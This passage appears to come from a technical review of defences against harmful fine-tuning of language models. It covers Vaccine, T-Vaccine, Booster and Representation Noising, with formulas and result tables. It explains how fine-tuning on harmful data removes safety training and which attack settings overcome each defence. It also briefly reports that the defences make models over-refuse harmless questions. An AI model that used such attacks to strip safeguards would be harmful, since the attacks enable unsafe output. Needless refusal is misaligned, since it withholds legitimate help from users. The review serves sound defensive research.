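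Still, Vaccine beat ordinary alignment in every main comparison, across three models and four tasks, and the advantage has since held up in an independent test. Lu and colleagues used Vaccine's recommended settings on Llama3.1-8B, a newer Meta model, with 10% harmful data. With Vaccine, the harmful score averaged 62.5 over four tasks, compared with 70.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was similar to the one in 2024, but the model still gave unsafe answers to most harmful prompts. Accuracy also fell more than before, from 82.8% to 75.1% on GSM8K.

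Vaccine's designers tested it only with supervised alignment, because reinforcement learning from human feedback needs several models in memory at once. Li and colleagues point out that all the work that followed in this line has also been tested only with supervised alignment. Researchers have also combined Vaccine with Booster, but the experiments in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* were too small to show whether this helps.

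### T-Vaccine: shifting only some of the layers

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Vaccine needs to shift every layer by shifting only the first layers of Llama2-7B and varying how many. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.6, with about 20 layers shifted, and rose to 23.8 with all 32. Shifting the last layers therefore seemed to use memory and weaken the defence.

Their method, T-Vaccine, chooses layers by how strongly harmful data acts on them. Every 200 steps, it runs a batch of harmful data through the model and measures the length $s_l$ of the gradient at each layer. It turns these lengths into probabilities:

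$$q_l = \frac{s_l}{\sum_k s_k}$$

At each training step, T-Vaccine uses these probabilities to draw eight layers at random. It then runs Vaccine's two passes, but shifts activations and trains weights only in those eight layers. It selects the last 10 layers of Llama2-7B less often because their gradients were much smaller than those of the first 20.

Unlike Vaccine, this method requires harmful data, although 200 examples were enough. The GPU does not have to store gradients and other training values for the frozen layers, so peak memory fell from 34.3 to 23.5 gigabytes, which just fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card.

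Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama2-7B, again with 1,000 examples based on SST2.

| | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, clean data | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| p = 10% | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| p = 20% | 71.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
| p = 40% | 79.2 | 59.9 | 48.3 |
| Average, including p = 5% | 39.5 | 28.0 | 19.8 |
| Average fine-tune accuracy | 94.4 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
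| Peak memory (GB) | 33.8 | 34.3 | 23.5 |

Vaccine looks considerably better here than in its own paper. All three models start with a harmful score of about 1 instead of 40 or 50, so nearly all of the final score comes from the customer's data. At a harmful ratio of 20%, Vaccine prevented more than a third of the increase seen with ordinary alignment, and T-Vaccine prevented more than half. As with the Booster baseline, the alignment data that Rosati and colleagues prepared probably explains much of the difference. If so, Vaccine works better when the provider has first taught the model to refuse consistently.

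T-Vaccine also had the lowest score on GSM8K, at 18.0, compared with 34.3 for Vaccine and 69.7 for ordinary alignment. The attack barely worked on Qwen2-7B, where even the ordinarily aligned model scored only 2.6, so there was little room for improvement.

It is less clear why T-Vaccine does better. It changes both which layers receive the shift and which layers the provider trains at each step, and the experiments do not separate their effects. Other studies disagree on which layers matter most for safety. The experiments in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* support Liu and colleagues' choice, because safety training mostly changed features in earlier layers, unlike every other kind of training in the study. But *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that fine-tuning guard models, which screen text for harmful content, on harmless data caused drift mainly in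 roughly the last third of the layers. Lu and colleagues found that holding a single early or middle layer in place during harmful training left the harmful score above 50, while holding the final layer reduced it to 5.8.

These findings may be compatible, since each study measured something different. A shift in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so it may be the most useful kind to train against during alignment. During an attack, however, training can adjust the later layers to work around a fixed early layer. It can't do this for a constraint on the final layer, because no layers follow it. A provider can't apply that constraint in advance because it has to be part of the customer's training.

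T-Vaccine's scores are also uneven. When Liu and colleagues set $\rho$ to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the harmful scores at p = 10% were 14.8, 16.2, 15.0, 19.8, 10.6 and 16.6. A real effect of $\rho$ would probably be smoother, so a difference of four or five points between two versions of the method may mean little. The nine-point advantage over Vaccine at the same harmful ratio is more convincing, particularly because T-Vaccine also scored lower at every other ratio. In outside experiments reported in *HarmRLVR* (2025), T-Vaccine reduced the success rate of supervised harmful fine-tuning by 6.0 points on a dataset of 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples, and by 14.7 points on another dataset.

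## Booster: weakening what each harmful training step achieves

Later in 2024, the group behind Vaccine developed Booster. At every step of alignment, Booster simulates one training step on harmful data, measures how far the harmful loss falls, and adjusts the model so that such a step lowers that loss less. The provider therefore needs harmful data as well as alignment data. Vaccine, by contrast, uses only alignment data to calculate the activation shifts it prepares a model for, and never simulates harmful training.

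### Harmful perturbation

Each step of a customer's training changes the weights slightly. Huang and colleagues call this change a harmful perturbation when it comes from harmful data. If $h(w)$ is the harmful loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, the perturbation is $-\eta \nabla h(w)$. (Here $h$ is a loss, unlike the measure of harmfulness in the four conditions.)

The idea for Booster came when Huang and colleagues compared training on harmful data with training on SST2 film reviews. Training on harmful data cut the harmful loss sharply, even on unseen examples, and the harmful score climbed. Training on the reviews raised the harmful loss slightly and barely changed the score. They concluded that harmful perturbation was the root of the problem and that a defence should reduce the effect of each one.

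Gradient descent lowers the loss on the data it trains on, so the drop in loss on those examples is expected. The drop on unseen examples is more useful. If different harmful examples push the weights in similar directions, a provider can use its own harmful data to prepare for a customer's.

### The objective

Let $f(w)$ be the loss on the alignment data. Booster looks for weights that solve

$$\min_w \; f(w) + \lambda \left[ h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right) \right]$$

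The part in brackets is a regularizer, an extra term that penalizes the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step on harmful data. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the step a fixed length, $\alpha$, however steep the loss is. $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted relative to the ordinary goal of learning safe answers. By default, $\lambda$ is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

The regularizer penalizes a large drop in the harmful loss rather than a low harmful loss. Huang and colleagues first tried to maximize the harmful loss after the simulated step, an approach similar to TAR, which another group had released about a month earlier. The loss grew out of control, and the model answered every prompt by repeating a single word.

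To train with this objective, the provider needs its gradient. If $w'$ stands for the weights after the simulated step, the exact gradient of the regularizer is

$$\nabla h(w) - J^{\top} \nabla h(w')$$

where $J$ describes how $w'$ moves when $w$ changes. The direction of the simulated step turns as the weights change, so calculating $J$ requires the second derivatives of the loss, which are very expensive to obtain for a model with billions of weights. Huang and colleagues replace $J$ with the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring the turn. They borrowed this shortcut from meta-learning, which trains models to adapt well to later tasks.

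The shortcut should introduce little error when $\alpha$ is small. The simulated step already points in the direction of steepest descent, so turning it slightly barely changes the drop, and the resulting error in the gradient shrinks with the square of $\alpha$.

Each training step then has four parts:

1. Calculate $\nabla f(w)$ on a batch of alignment data.
2. Calculate $\nabla h(w)$ on a batch of harmful data.
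3. Move the weights temporarily to $w'$ and calculate $\nabla h(w')$ on the same harmful batch.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with all three gradients:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \left( \nabla f(w_t) + \lambda \left[ \nabla h(w_t) - \nabla h(w'_t) \right] \right)$$

As with Vaccine, the customer's training later runs as usual.

### Flattening the harmful loss

A first-order approximation makes the regularizer's effect clearer. For a small step,

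$$h(w') \approx h(w) - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)^{\top} \nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|} = h(w) - \alpha \|\nabla h(w)\|$$

so the drop is approximately $\alpha \|\nabla h(w)\|$. Nguyen and colleagues use this expansion to justify a closely related term in BECON, their own defence. The level of the harmful loss cancels out and only its slope remains. Booster therefore makes the harmful loss flatter around the aligned weights, but nothing in the regularizer pushes that loss up.

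An invented example with a single weight shows why this slows an attack. Suppose the harmful loss is a valley with its lowest point at $w^*$:

$$h(w) = \frac{a}{2}(w - w^*)^2$$

The aligned weight is at distance 2 from $w^*$, and the simulated step has length 0.1. A smaller $a$ means a flatter valley.

| | $a = 1$ | $a = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the aligned weight | 2 | 0.5 |
| Harmful loss before the step | 2 | 0.5 |
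| Harmful loss after the step | 1.805 | 0.451 |
| Drop | 0.195 | 0.049 |
| Steps of real training ($\eta = 0.1$) to get within 0.2 of $w^*$ | 22 | 91 |

Flattening the valley to a quarter of its steepness cuts the drop to about a quarter and makes the attack take about four times as many steps. But the lowest point stays at the same distance, and enough training will reach it. An attacker could also return to 22 steps by quadrupling the learning rate. Booster therefore offers weak resistance at best. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a Booster-aligned Llama2-7B on harmful data alone, its harmful score was 2.6 after 10 epochs, 24.3 after 20 and 48.8 after 50.

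The flatter valley also starts with a lower harmful loss, and Huang and colleagues measured a similar effect in a real model. Ordinary alignment raised the harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, but alignment with Booster raised it only to 1.74. Both models learned their safe answers almost perfectly, with alignment losses of 0.013 and 0.019. In slides for a March 2025 talk, Huang and colleagues compared this with the curve they had hoped for, in which the harmful loss starts high and stays high. They conjectured that the regularizer changes how learning to refuse affects the harmful loss.

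The slope of the harmful loss can shrink because the loss surface gets flatter or because the weights move closer to its minimum. Moving closer would make the model more harmful, and only the alignment loss prevents it. A low harmful loss at the start doesn't show which has happened, but the way it changes during fine-tuning does. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the ordinarily aligned model's harmful loss fell quickly, while the Booster model's fell slowly. The ordinary model started with a much higher harmful loss but had the lower one after 2,000 steps.

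A model can have a low harmful loss and still refuse, because refusing mainly requires making the first words of a compliant answer unlikely, while the loss covers the whole answer. But the low loss suggests that Booster leaves intact most of what the model would need to give harmful answers.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of flattening. It presents a related method for finding weights around which the harmful loss is flat, with an update rule that becomes Booster's when its strength is constant. The team measured each example's gradient just before customer training. In the model aligned with this method, harmful examples had smaller gradients than harmless ones. After ordinary alignment, the harmful gradients were still large by comparison.

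### What the original experiments found

Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B with each method, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples that mixed SST2 with harmful data. Representation Noising, another alignment-stage defence, uses the same harmful data as Booster but tries to erase the model's internal traces of harmful text.

| Harmful ratio | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Representation Noising | Booster | Accuracy, ordinary alignment | Accuracy, Booster |
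|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 81.5 | 92.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 20.7 | 4.8 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 32.1 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 14.2 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 55.5 | 25.5 | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| Average | 33.6 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 10.9 | 90.4 | 93.0 |

Booster outperformed the other two defences by a wide margin at every ratio above zero. It prevented about 86% of the increase in the harmful score at a ratio of 5% and about 61% at 20%. Its protection weakened as the customer's data became more harmful, but much more slowly than Vaccine's.

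Booster did not reduce accuracy on the customer's task, and on clean data it raised accuracy by 11 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary alignment overfits, which makes the model tend to refuse even harmless requests, and that the regularizer limits this overfitting. Booster also preserved existing abilities better than Vaccine. Before any customer training, Google's Gemma2-9B solved 13.8% of GSM8K problems after ordinary alignment, 13.4% after Booster and 9.5% after Vaccine.

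### Other models, other tasks and a retest

Nguyen and colleagues found that the alignment, attack and test sets overlapped in earlier work, including the original experiments, so some defences may have had an unfair advantage. They built three separate sets from BeaverTails and retested Booster at a harmful ratio of 20%, averaging most results over three runs. The table shows harmful scores from the original experiments and the retest. AG News is a set of news articles that the model must sort by topic.

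| Model and task | Ordinary, p = 10% (Huang and colleagues) | Vaccine | Booster | Ordinary, p = 20% (Nguyen and colleagues) | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, SST2 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama2-7B, AG News | 30.7 | 25.2 | 7.1 | 34.6 | 39.7 | 15.9 |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 23.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 9.1 |
| Llama2-7B, AlpacaEval | 40.7 | 43.4 | 36.7 | 39.5 | 55.9 | 36.9 |
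| Gemma2-9B, SST2 | 64.3 | 45.0 | 11.2 | 40.8 | 51.7 | 28.5 |
| Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | 26.4 | 18.0 | 2.3 | 32.1 | 38.2 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, SST2 | 25.5 | 16.8 | 1.6 | 33.9 | 29.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 37.9 | 10.2 | 4.9 | 14.5 | 18.2 | 2.2 |

(In their main comparison of tasks, Huang and colleagues list lower GSM8K scores for Llama2-7B, 14.8 for ordinary alignment and 6.4 for Booster. These appear to come from a harmful ratio of 5%, so the table uses their separate results at 10%.)

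Booster did better in the retest than Vaccine, which often did worse than ordinary alignment. Booster's advantage was smallest on Gemma2-9B, where it reduced the harmful score by less than a third on both tasks. The two groups used different harmful ratios and training settings, so the overlap in the data may not be why their results differed.

Booster's clear failure in both experiments was on AlpacaEval, the set of open-ended instructions, where it lowered the harmful score by only 4.0 points in the first and 2.6 in the second. One likely reason is that both groups trained on AlpacaEval for 100 epochs instead of 20. Although the dataset was smaller, the model went through about 3.5 times as many harmful examples as in the other tasks, and a defence that only slows an attack should do badly with that much training. The task may also contribute, since training a model to answer any instruction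 fully is closer to training it to comply than teaching it to sort film reviews is. Neither group tested these explanations separately. Lisa, which acts during the customer's training, kept the score on AlpacaEval at 14.3 in the original experiment.

Booster still helps on a newer model, though the benefit depends on the task. In Nguyen and colleagues' BECON experiments on Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba released in 2025, Booster cut the harmful score from 17.5 to 4.0 on SST2 and from 15.4 to 2.1 on AG News, but only from 7.8 to 6.9 on GSM8K. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.5% to 70.8%.

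### Sensitivity to the settings

Huang and colleagues varied three settings one at a time, again with SST2 and 10% harmful data.

| $\lambda$ | Harmful score | $\alpha$ | Harmful score | Harmful examples used in alignment | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.6 | 0 | 31.8 | 5 | 65.9 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 0.01 | 4.7 | 10 | 61.0 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 20 | 54.0 |
| 50 | 23.4 | 0.5 | 72.4 | 50 | 5.1 |
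| 100 | 77.2 | 1 | 78.0 | 100 | 2.3 |
| | | | | 500 | 5.0 |
| | | | | 5,000 | 4.0 |

The default configuration scored 8.3 in one test and 4.0 in another, so differences of about four points may be noise. Booster's failures are much larger than that, and with a badly chosen setting it left the model more than twice as harmful as ordinary alignment did.

$\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are not interchangeable, even though in the first-order approximation only their product $\lambda\alpha$ matters, as the penalty on the slope. Raising $\lambda$ to 50 makes the product 5 and gives a harmful score of 23.4, while raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 makes it only 2.5 and gives 72.4. A long simulated step evidently raises the harmful score in some way that the product doesn't capture.

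The valley example suggests how too long a simulated step could weaken the defence. At distance 2 with $a = 1$, a step of length 5 jumps over the lowest point and lands at distance 3 on the other side, where the harmful loss is 4.5 instead of 2. The regularizer rewards this rise, and a steeper valley would make the rise larger. Training would therefore favour a steep valley, which real harmful training, with its small steps, could descend quickly. Huang and colleagues explain more simply that a step that is too long no longer resembles the harmful training it is meant to simulate. They say a high $\lambda$ fails because the model can't learn the safe answers properly.

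Li and colleagues also list the step size as a weakness of the method. A provider must choose the settings once, before it knows its customers' tasks, but the best settings differ between tasks. Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in Antibody by recalculating $\lambda$ at every step. Their formula keeps $\lambda$ at a base value when the alignment gradient has no effect on flatness, raises it when learning safe answers conflicts with flattening the harmful loss, and lowers it when learning safe answers already flattens that loss. Adding this formula to Booster cut the harmful score on AG News from 15.9 to 9.0.

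Fifty harmful examples were enough, which makes Booster practical for a provider that doesn't want to collect thousands. However, using only 20 was worse than using none. Over 10,000 alignment steps in batches of 10, the model would process each of those 20 examples about 5,000 times. It may have flattened the loss around those examples without affecting others, or learned to give the harmful answers.

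Booster needs far more alignment data than harmful data. In the Antibody experiments, Nguyen and colleagues reduced both together. With about 5,000 examples of each, the average harmful score over SST2, AG News and GSM8K was 13.1. With 2,500 it was 25.0, and with 1,000 it was 39.3, higher than the 31.6 that ordinary alignment reached with the full set. Since 50 harmful examples had been enough in the earlier test, the scores probably rose because there were too few alignment examples.

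All these tests took the harmful data for both the defence and the attack from BeaverTails. Li and colleagues point out that researchers have not systematically tested such defences against harmful data from other sources.

### The cost of alignment

Three groups of measurements cover most of the methods that researchers compare with Booster, all for Llama2-7B. The memory figures are peaks in gigabytes.

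| | Hours (Huang and colleagues) | Memory | Hours (Nguyen and colleagues, *Antibody*) | Memory | Hours (Nguyen and colleagues, BECON) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 0.54 | 49.3 | 1.00 | 53.7 | | |
| Vaccine | 1.06 | 50.5 | 1.98 | 54.7 | | |
| Booster | 1.86 | 57.9 | 5.09 | 64.4 | | |
| Representation Noising | 2.69 | 72.5 | | | 2.6 | 87.1 |
| TAR | | | | | 2.7 | 78.1 |
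| Antibody | | | 5.81 | 64.6 | | |
| BECON | | | | | 5.7 | 60.0 |

Booster's three gradient calculations should take about three times as long as ordinary alignment. Huang and colleagues measured 3.4 times as long, and Nguyen and colleagues 5.1 times. Booster also needs extra memory for the additional gradients and the batch of harmful data. Even the slowest method in the table finished in under six hours, and Nguyen and colleagues ran each Antibody experiment on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. For a model of this size, the time and memory needed for alignment are a poor reason to choose a weaker defence. None of these measurements includes a model with hundreds of billions of weights, so this conclusion doesn't extend to models that large.

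### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine changes how the model learns from alignment data, while Booster adds a term that depends on harmful data, so a provider can use both. Huang and colleagues combined them by replacing Booster's alignment loss $f$ with the loss under Vaccine's worst-case shift:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; f_\epsilon(w) + \lambda \left[ h(w) - h(w') \right]$$

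The shift $\epsilon$ does not appear in the second term, so the formula for the worst shift is the same as in Vaccine. Each step now needs four passes through the model, two on alignment data and two on harmful data.

They tested Booster combined with Vaccine using only 500 alignment examples, which weakened all the methods. After training on 1,000 customer examples with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 60.2 with Vaccine, 26.6 with Booster and 23.8 with both. Across five sizes of customer dataset, the harmful scores averaged 62.1, 45.1 and 41.2. The combination had the lowest score at every size, and its accuracy was 0.7 points lower than with Booster alone. Most of the protection comes from Booster, and Vaccine adds a few points. That gain is about as large as the variation between Booster's own results, so it could be due to chance. Chance would be a less likely explanation for a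 gain at all five sizes if each test used a newly aligned model.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a workshop paper from November 2026, examines what each part contributes. The researchers trained an aligned Llama2-7B for one epoch on 500 harmful examples and no harmless ones. They counted refusals on ten harmful prompts and used OpenAI's moderation service to score the answers' content from 0 to 1, where lower is safer.

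| | Moderation score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster only | 0.401 | 50% |
| Both, first run | 0.315 | 20% |
| Both, second run | 0.329 | 40% |

The researchers tentatively suggest that Vaccine's shifts make the content of the answers less harmful, while Booster's term helps the model keep refusing. Doubling the size of the shifts from 2 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.329 to 0.221, which gives some support to the first claim. The second claim depends on the 50% refusal rate in the table, which is five refusals out of ten, compared with two in the first combined run and four in the second. Neither difference is statistically significant, and varying $\lambda$ by a factor of 1,000 only moved the refusal rate between 30% and 40%.

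A more basic problem is that the main comparison set $\lambda$ to 0.001, while Booster's default is 5. In the original experiments, even a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gave little protection, leaving a harmful score of 25.6. The model labelled "Booster only" may therefore have been close to an ordinarily aligned one, but the comparison didn't include an ordinarily aligned model to check this against.

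## Representation Noising: erasing the traces of harmful text

Booster slows harmful training but leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place. A few months earlier, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues tried to erase that knowledge in *Representation Noising*. They trained a model to make its activations on harmful text resemble random noise, hoping that later harmful training would have little to build on. They designed the method, also called RepNoise, for models with public weights. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *Gradient Immunity* (2026).

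### The premise

The method starts from a suspicion that safety training teaches a model to avoid harmful text without removing its ability to write it. The team drew on experiments by Samyak Jain, Andrew Lee, Boyi Wei and their colleagues, which suggested that fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper of new behaviour around existing abilities and that safe behaviour depends on a small share of the weights. The experiments also suggested that safety training bypasses harmful representations, the activations a model forms on harmful text, but leaves them intact. If so, an attacker has little to teach the model and only needs to remove the bypass. Li and colleagues think this explains why harmful fine-tuning is so efficient.

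Consistent with this, the team found that training Llama2-7B-chat on refusals to another 10,000 harmful questions gave it no protection against harmful fine-tuning.

### Mutual information

To define erasing, the team used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $X$ is a piece of text and $Z$ is the model's activations on it, then

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

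Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the text before seeing the activations, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the text is one of four equally likely sentences, so $H(X)$ is 2 bits. If each sentence produces different activations, the activations identify the sentence and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the activations only narrow the text down to two equally likely sentences, the mutual information is 1 bit. If every sentence produces the same random noise, the mutual information is zero.

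A related quantity, $I(Z;Y)$, measures how well the activations predict the words $Y$ that the model should produce. The team defines removing information as reducing $I(Z;Y)$ on harmful text until the activations no longer contain everything the model needs to predict that text.

### The theorem

The link to resistance comes from a theorem about how likely training is to lead from one set of weights to another. Let $w_0$ be the weights at release and $w^*$ the weights at which the harmful loss $h$ is lowest. The team approximates the probability of reaching $w^*$ as

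$$P(w_0 \to w^*) \approx e^{-[h(w^*) - h(w_0)]} \int e^{-\int_0^{t^*} \nabla h(w_t)\,dt}\, dw$$

The first factor depends on the difference between the starting and final losses. The integral adds up the possible training paths and gives less weight to paths with large gradients, which the team treats as harder to follow. According to the theorem, the starting weights that minimize this probability are those that minimize $I(X;Z)$ on harmful text.

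The proof relies on an earlier result that raising a model's loss on some text lowers $I(Z;Y)$ for that text. The team argues that a higher loss also widens the gap to $w^*$ and enlarges the gradients, both of which should make $w^*$ harder to reach. The proof then uses the data processing inequality, $I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$, which means that activations can't pass on more information about the text than they contain. Reducing $I(X;Z)$ therefore limits what the model can predict.

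These steps require strong assumptions. The team ignores the randomness of real training and sets a term for the divergence of the gradients to zero, although it acknowledges that this term might play a major role. The team also assumes that lower mutual information means a higher loss. The inequality only gives an upper bound, and lowering that bound does not necessarily lower the quantity it limits.

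The formula as printed also conflicts with the proof, because its first factor grows when the starting loss rises, which makes $w^*$ easier to reach when the proof needs it to be harder. The idea that large gradients protect a model is hard to reconcile with Booster, which slows harmful training by making gradients smaller. According to the conference slides for *Representation Noising*, the method is not an optimal way to minimize the probability and needs empirical validation. The theorem explains why the team tried the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

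### The three-part loss

RepNoise looks for weights that solve

$$\min_w \; f(w) + \alpha N(w) - \beta h(w)$$

The stability term, $f$, is the loss on harmless data. In the main experiments, this data consists of refusals to the harmful questions, so $f$ is the same kind of alignment loss as in Booster. The ascent term, $-\beta h$, rewards a high loss on harmful text. The noise term, $N$, measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. The team added it because a model can become bad at producing harmful text while its activations still contain plenty of information about that text.

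In the theory, $N$ is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the activations followed the same Gaussian distribution for every harmful text, they would reveal nothing about which text the model had read. But the team has only samples of the activations, not their true distribution. KL divergence is also not a true distance, since swapping the two distributions changes the result. In practice, the team uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which it can estimate from samples and minimize by gradient descent:

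$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(n,n')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,n)]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are activations on harmful text, and $n$ and $n'$ are samples of noise. The kernel $k$ is close to 1 for similar points and close to 0 for distant ones. MMD is zero when activations are, on average, as similar to noise as they are to each other.

This substitution weakens the connection to the theorem. The KL term compares the activations for each text with noise, while MMD pools the activations for many texts before comparing them with noise. The pool can resemble noise even if each text still has distinct activations, so a low MMD doesn't establish that the information is gone.

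Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of harmful questions, each with a safe and a harmful answer, and mask the words that the two versions share. This keeps the noise and ascent terms from damaging the model's understanding of the question.
2. Calculate the loss on the safe answers.
3. Run the harmful answers through the model and collect the activations at every layer.
4. At each layer, calculate the MMD from fresh noise. Then apply the model's output head, which normally turns the last layer's activations into word probabilities, to measure how well that layer alone predicts the harmful answer.
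5. Average both measurements over the layers, take the logarithm of the average harmful loss so that it doesn't dominate, and update the weights.

The paper's main formula attaches $\alpha$ to the noise and $\beta$ to the harmful loss, but its algorithm does the reverse, and its appendices use both conventions. The settings for the main results, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, are therefore ambiguous.

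### Results against the four conditions

The team tested RepNoise mainly on the safety-trained Llama2-7B-chat. Each attack fine-tuned the model for one epoch on only harmful data from BeaverTails. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer to an unseen question was harmful, and the table shows the average. "Ascent and stability" is RepNoise without the noise term or the layer-by-layer calculation.

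| | Before attack | 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, 0.00003 | 1,000 examples, 0.00008 | 10,000 examples, 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine ($\rho = 10$) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Ascent only | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Ascent and stability | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
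| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Only RepNoise withstood all these attacks. The result for the attack in the last column was similar when an OpenAI model instead rated harm on a five-point scale. It gave the undefended model's answers 4.27 and the RepNoise model's 1.81, compared with 1.23 for the original model before any attack. RepNoise also resisted training on toxic text when the team had used such text to build the defence, with toxicity scores of at most 0.07.

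In these tests, the team built the defence from the same examples that it used in the attack, which is the best case for a defender. The overlap did not matter much. When the team used 5,000 examples for the defence and 5,000 others for the attack, harmfulness was between 0.08 and 0.12.

Harmfulness scores were even lower for larger and smaller models, at most 0.05 for Llama2-13B-chat and 0.12 for four Qwen models, and often exactly zero. Some of these scores are misleading because, according to the team, very low ones often mean that the model broke down during the attack. One Qwen model showed this self-destructive resistance after 500 steps of harmful training, when it answered a question about stealing corn with a garbled sentence about people eating corn.

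To test stability, the team compared Llama2-7B-chat with and without RepNoise on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, ethics and bias. No score changed by more than two percentage points. The change was larger on a test of excessive caution, where the original model fully answered 88% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous and the RepNoise model fully answered 71%. Most of the difference was in partial refusals, where the model gave an answer but added an objection. A customer might well notice this, though standard benchmarks would not reveal it.

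The RepNoise model learned the five harmless tasks about as well as the original. On the video-game task, both models reached a score of 0.83, starting from 0.19 and 0.20. The team then attacked the models it had trained on these tasks. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.08 in four cases but rose to 0.27 in the model trained on Dutch and English news reports, so harmless training may weaken the defence.

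To test generalization, the team left five categories of harm, including violent crime and privacy violations, out of the defence's training data and then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on each one. The defended model's harmfulness score never exceeded 0.14, while the undefended model scored between 0.40 and 0.81. This was still an in-domain test, since every category came from the BeaverTails dataset.

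### Did the training remove information?

The team conjectured that RepNoise works because it removes information at every layer, and it ran several tests of this.

The team first measured how far each layer's weights were from those of a harmfully fine-tuned model. With only the ascent and stability terms, the differences were largest in the last layers, while with RepNoise they were spread more evenly. This is evidence that the defence changes the whole network but, as the team acknowledged, the distance between weights doesn't measure what the weights do.

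The next test applied the output head to the activations at each layer and calculated the probability of harmful and harmless texts. The simpler defence made harmful text less likely mainly near the last layer, while RepNoise did so throughout the model. But RepNoise trains the model to do badly on almost exactly this measurement, so the result mostly confirms that the training worked. A layer could still hold the information in a form that the output head can't decode.

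The most direct evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that use a layer's activations to predict whether a text is harmful. The team trained them on activations from 15,000 BeaverTails examples, half of them unsafe. Harmful fine-tuning of the undefended model didn't make the probes more accurate, which supports the premise that an attack uses information the model already has. The probes were significantly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the original, and an attack did not restore their accuracy.

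That RepNoise model was an earlier version, with $\beta = 4$. When the team repeated the test with the settings used for the main results, average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.065$). The earlier version lost more information, yet it was a much worse defence. After the strongest attack in the table, its harmfulness was 0.65, compared with 0.12 for the main version. This is hard to explain if removing information is what protects the model.

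The probes are also limited because they measure whether a model can recognize harmful text, not whether it can write it. A model that can no longer explain how to make a weapon might still recognize a question about weapons, and ideally it should, so that it can refuse. A linear probe also misses information that a more complex classifier could find.

In the last test, the team froze some layers while applying RepNoise and then attacked the model.

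| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples, 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, 0.00003 | 1,000 examples, 0.00006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Undefended model | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Freezing layers 0 to 10 eliminated the defence. Unlike the other tests, this one intervenes on the model, so it is good evidence that RepNoise depends on changes to the early layers. It doesn't show that those changes remove information, because a defence that only made the early layers hard to train could give the same result. Oddly, freezing the last layer alone ruined the defence against 10,000 examples, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last layer, did not. Each result comes from a single run, so this difference could easily be chance.

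Later work by the method's first author points to another explanation. When Rosati and colleagues combined RepNoise with SpecDef in 2026, the model at first became easier to attack. They suggested that RepNoise may work by reducing the curvature of the loss, which could slow harmful training while leaving the information in place.

### Where the defence failed

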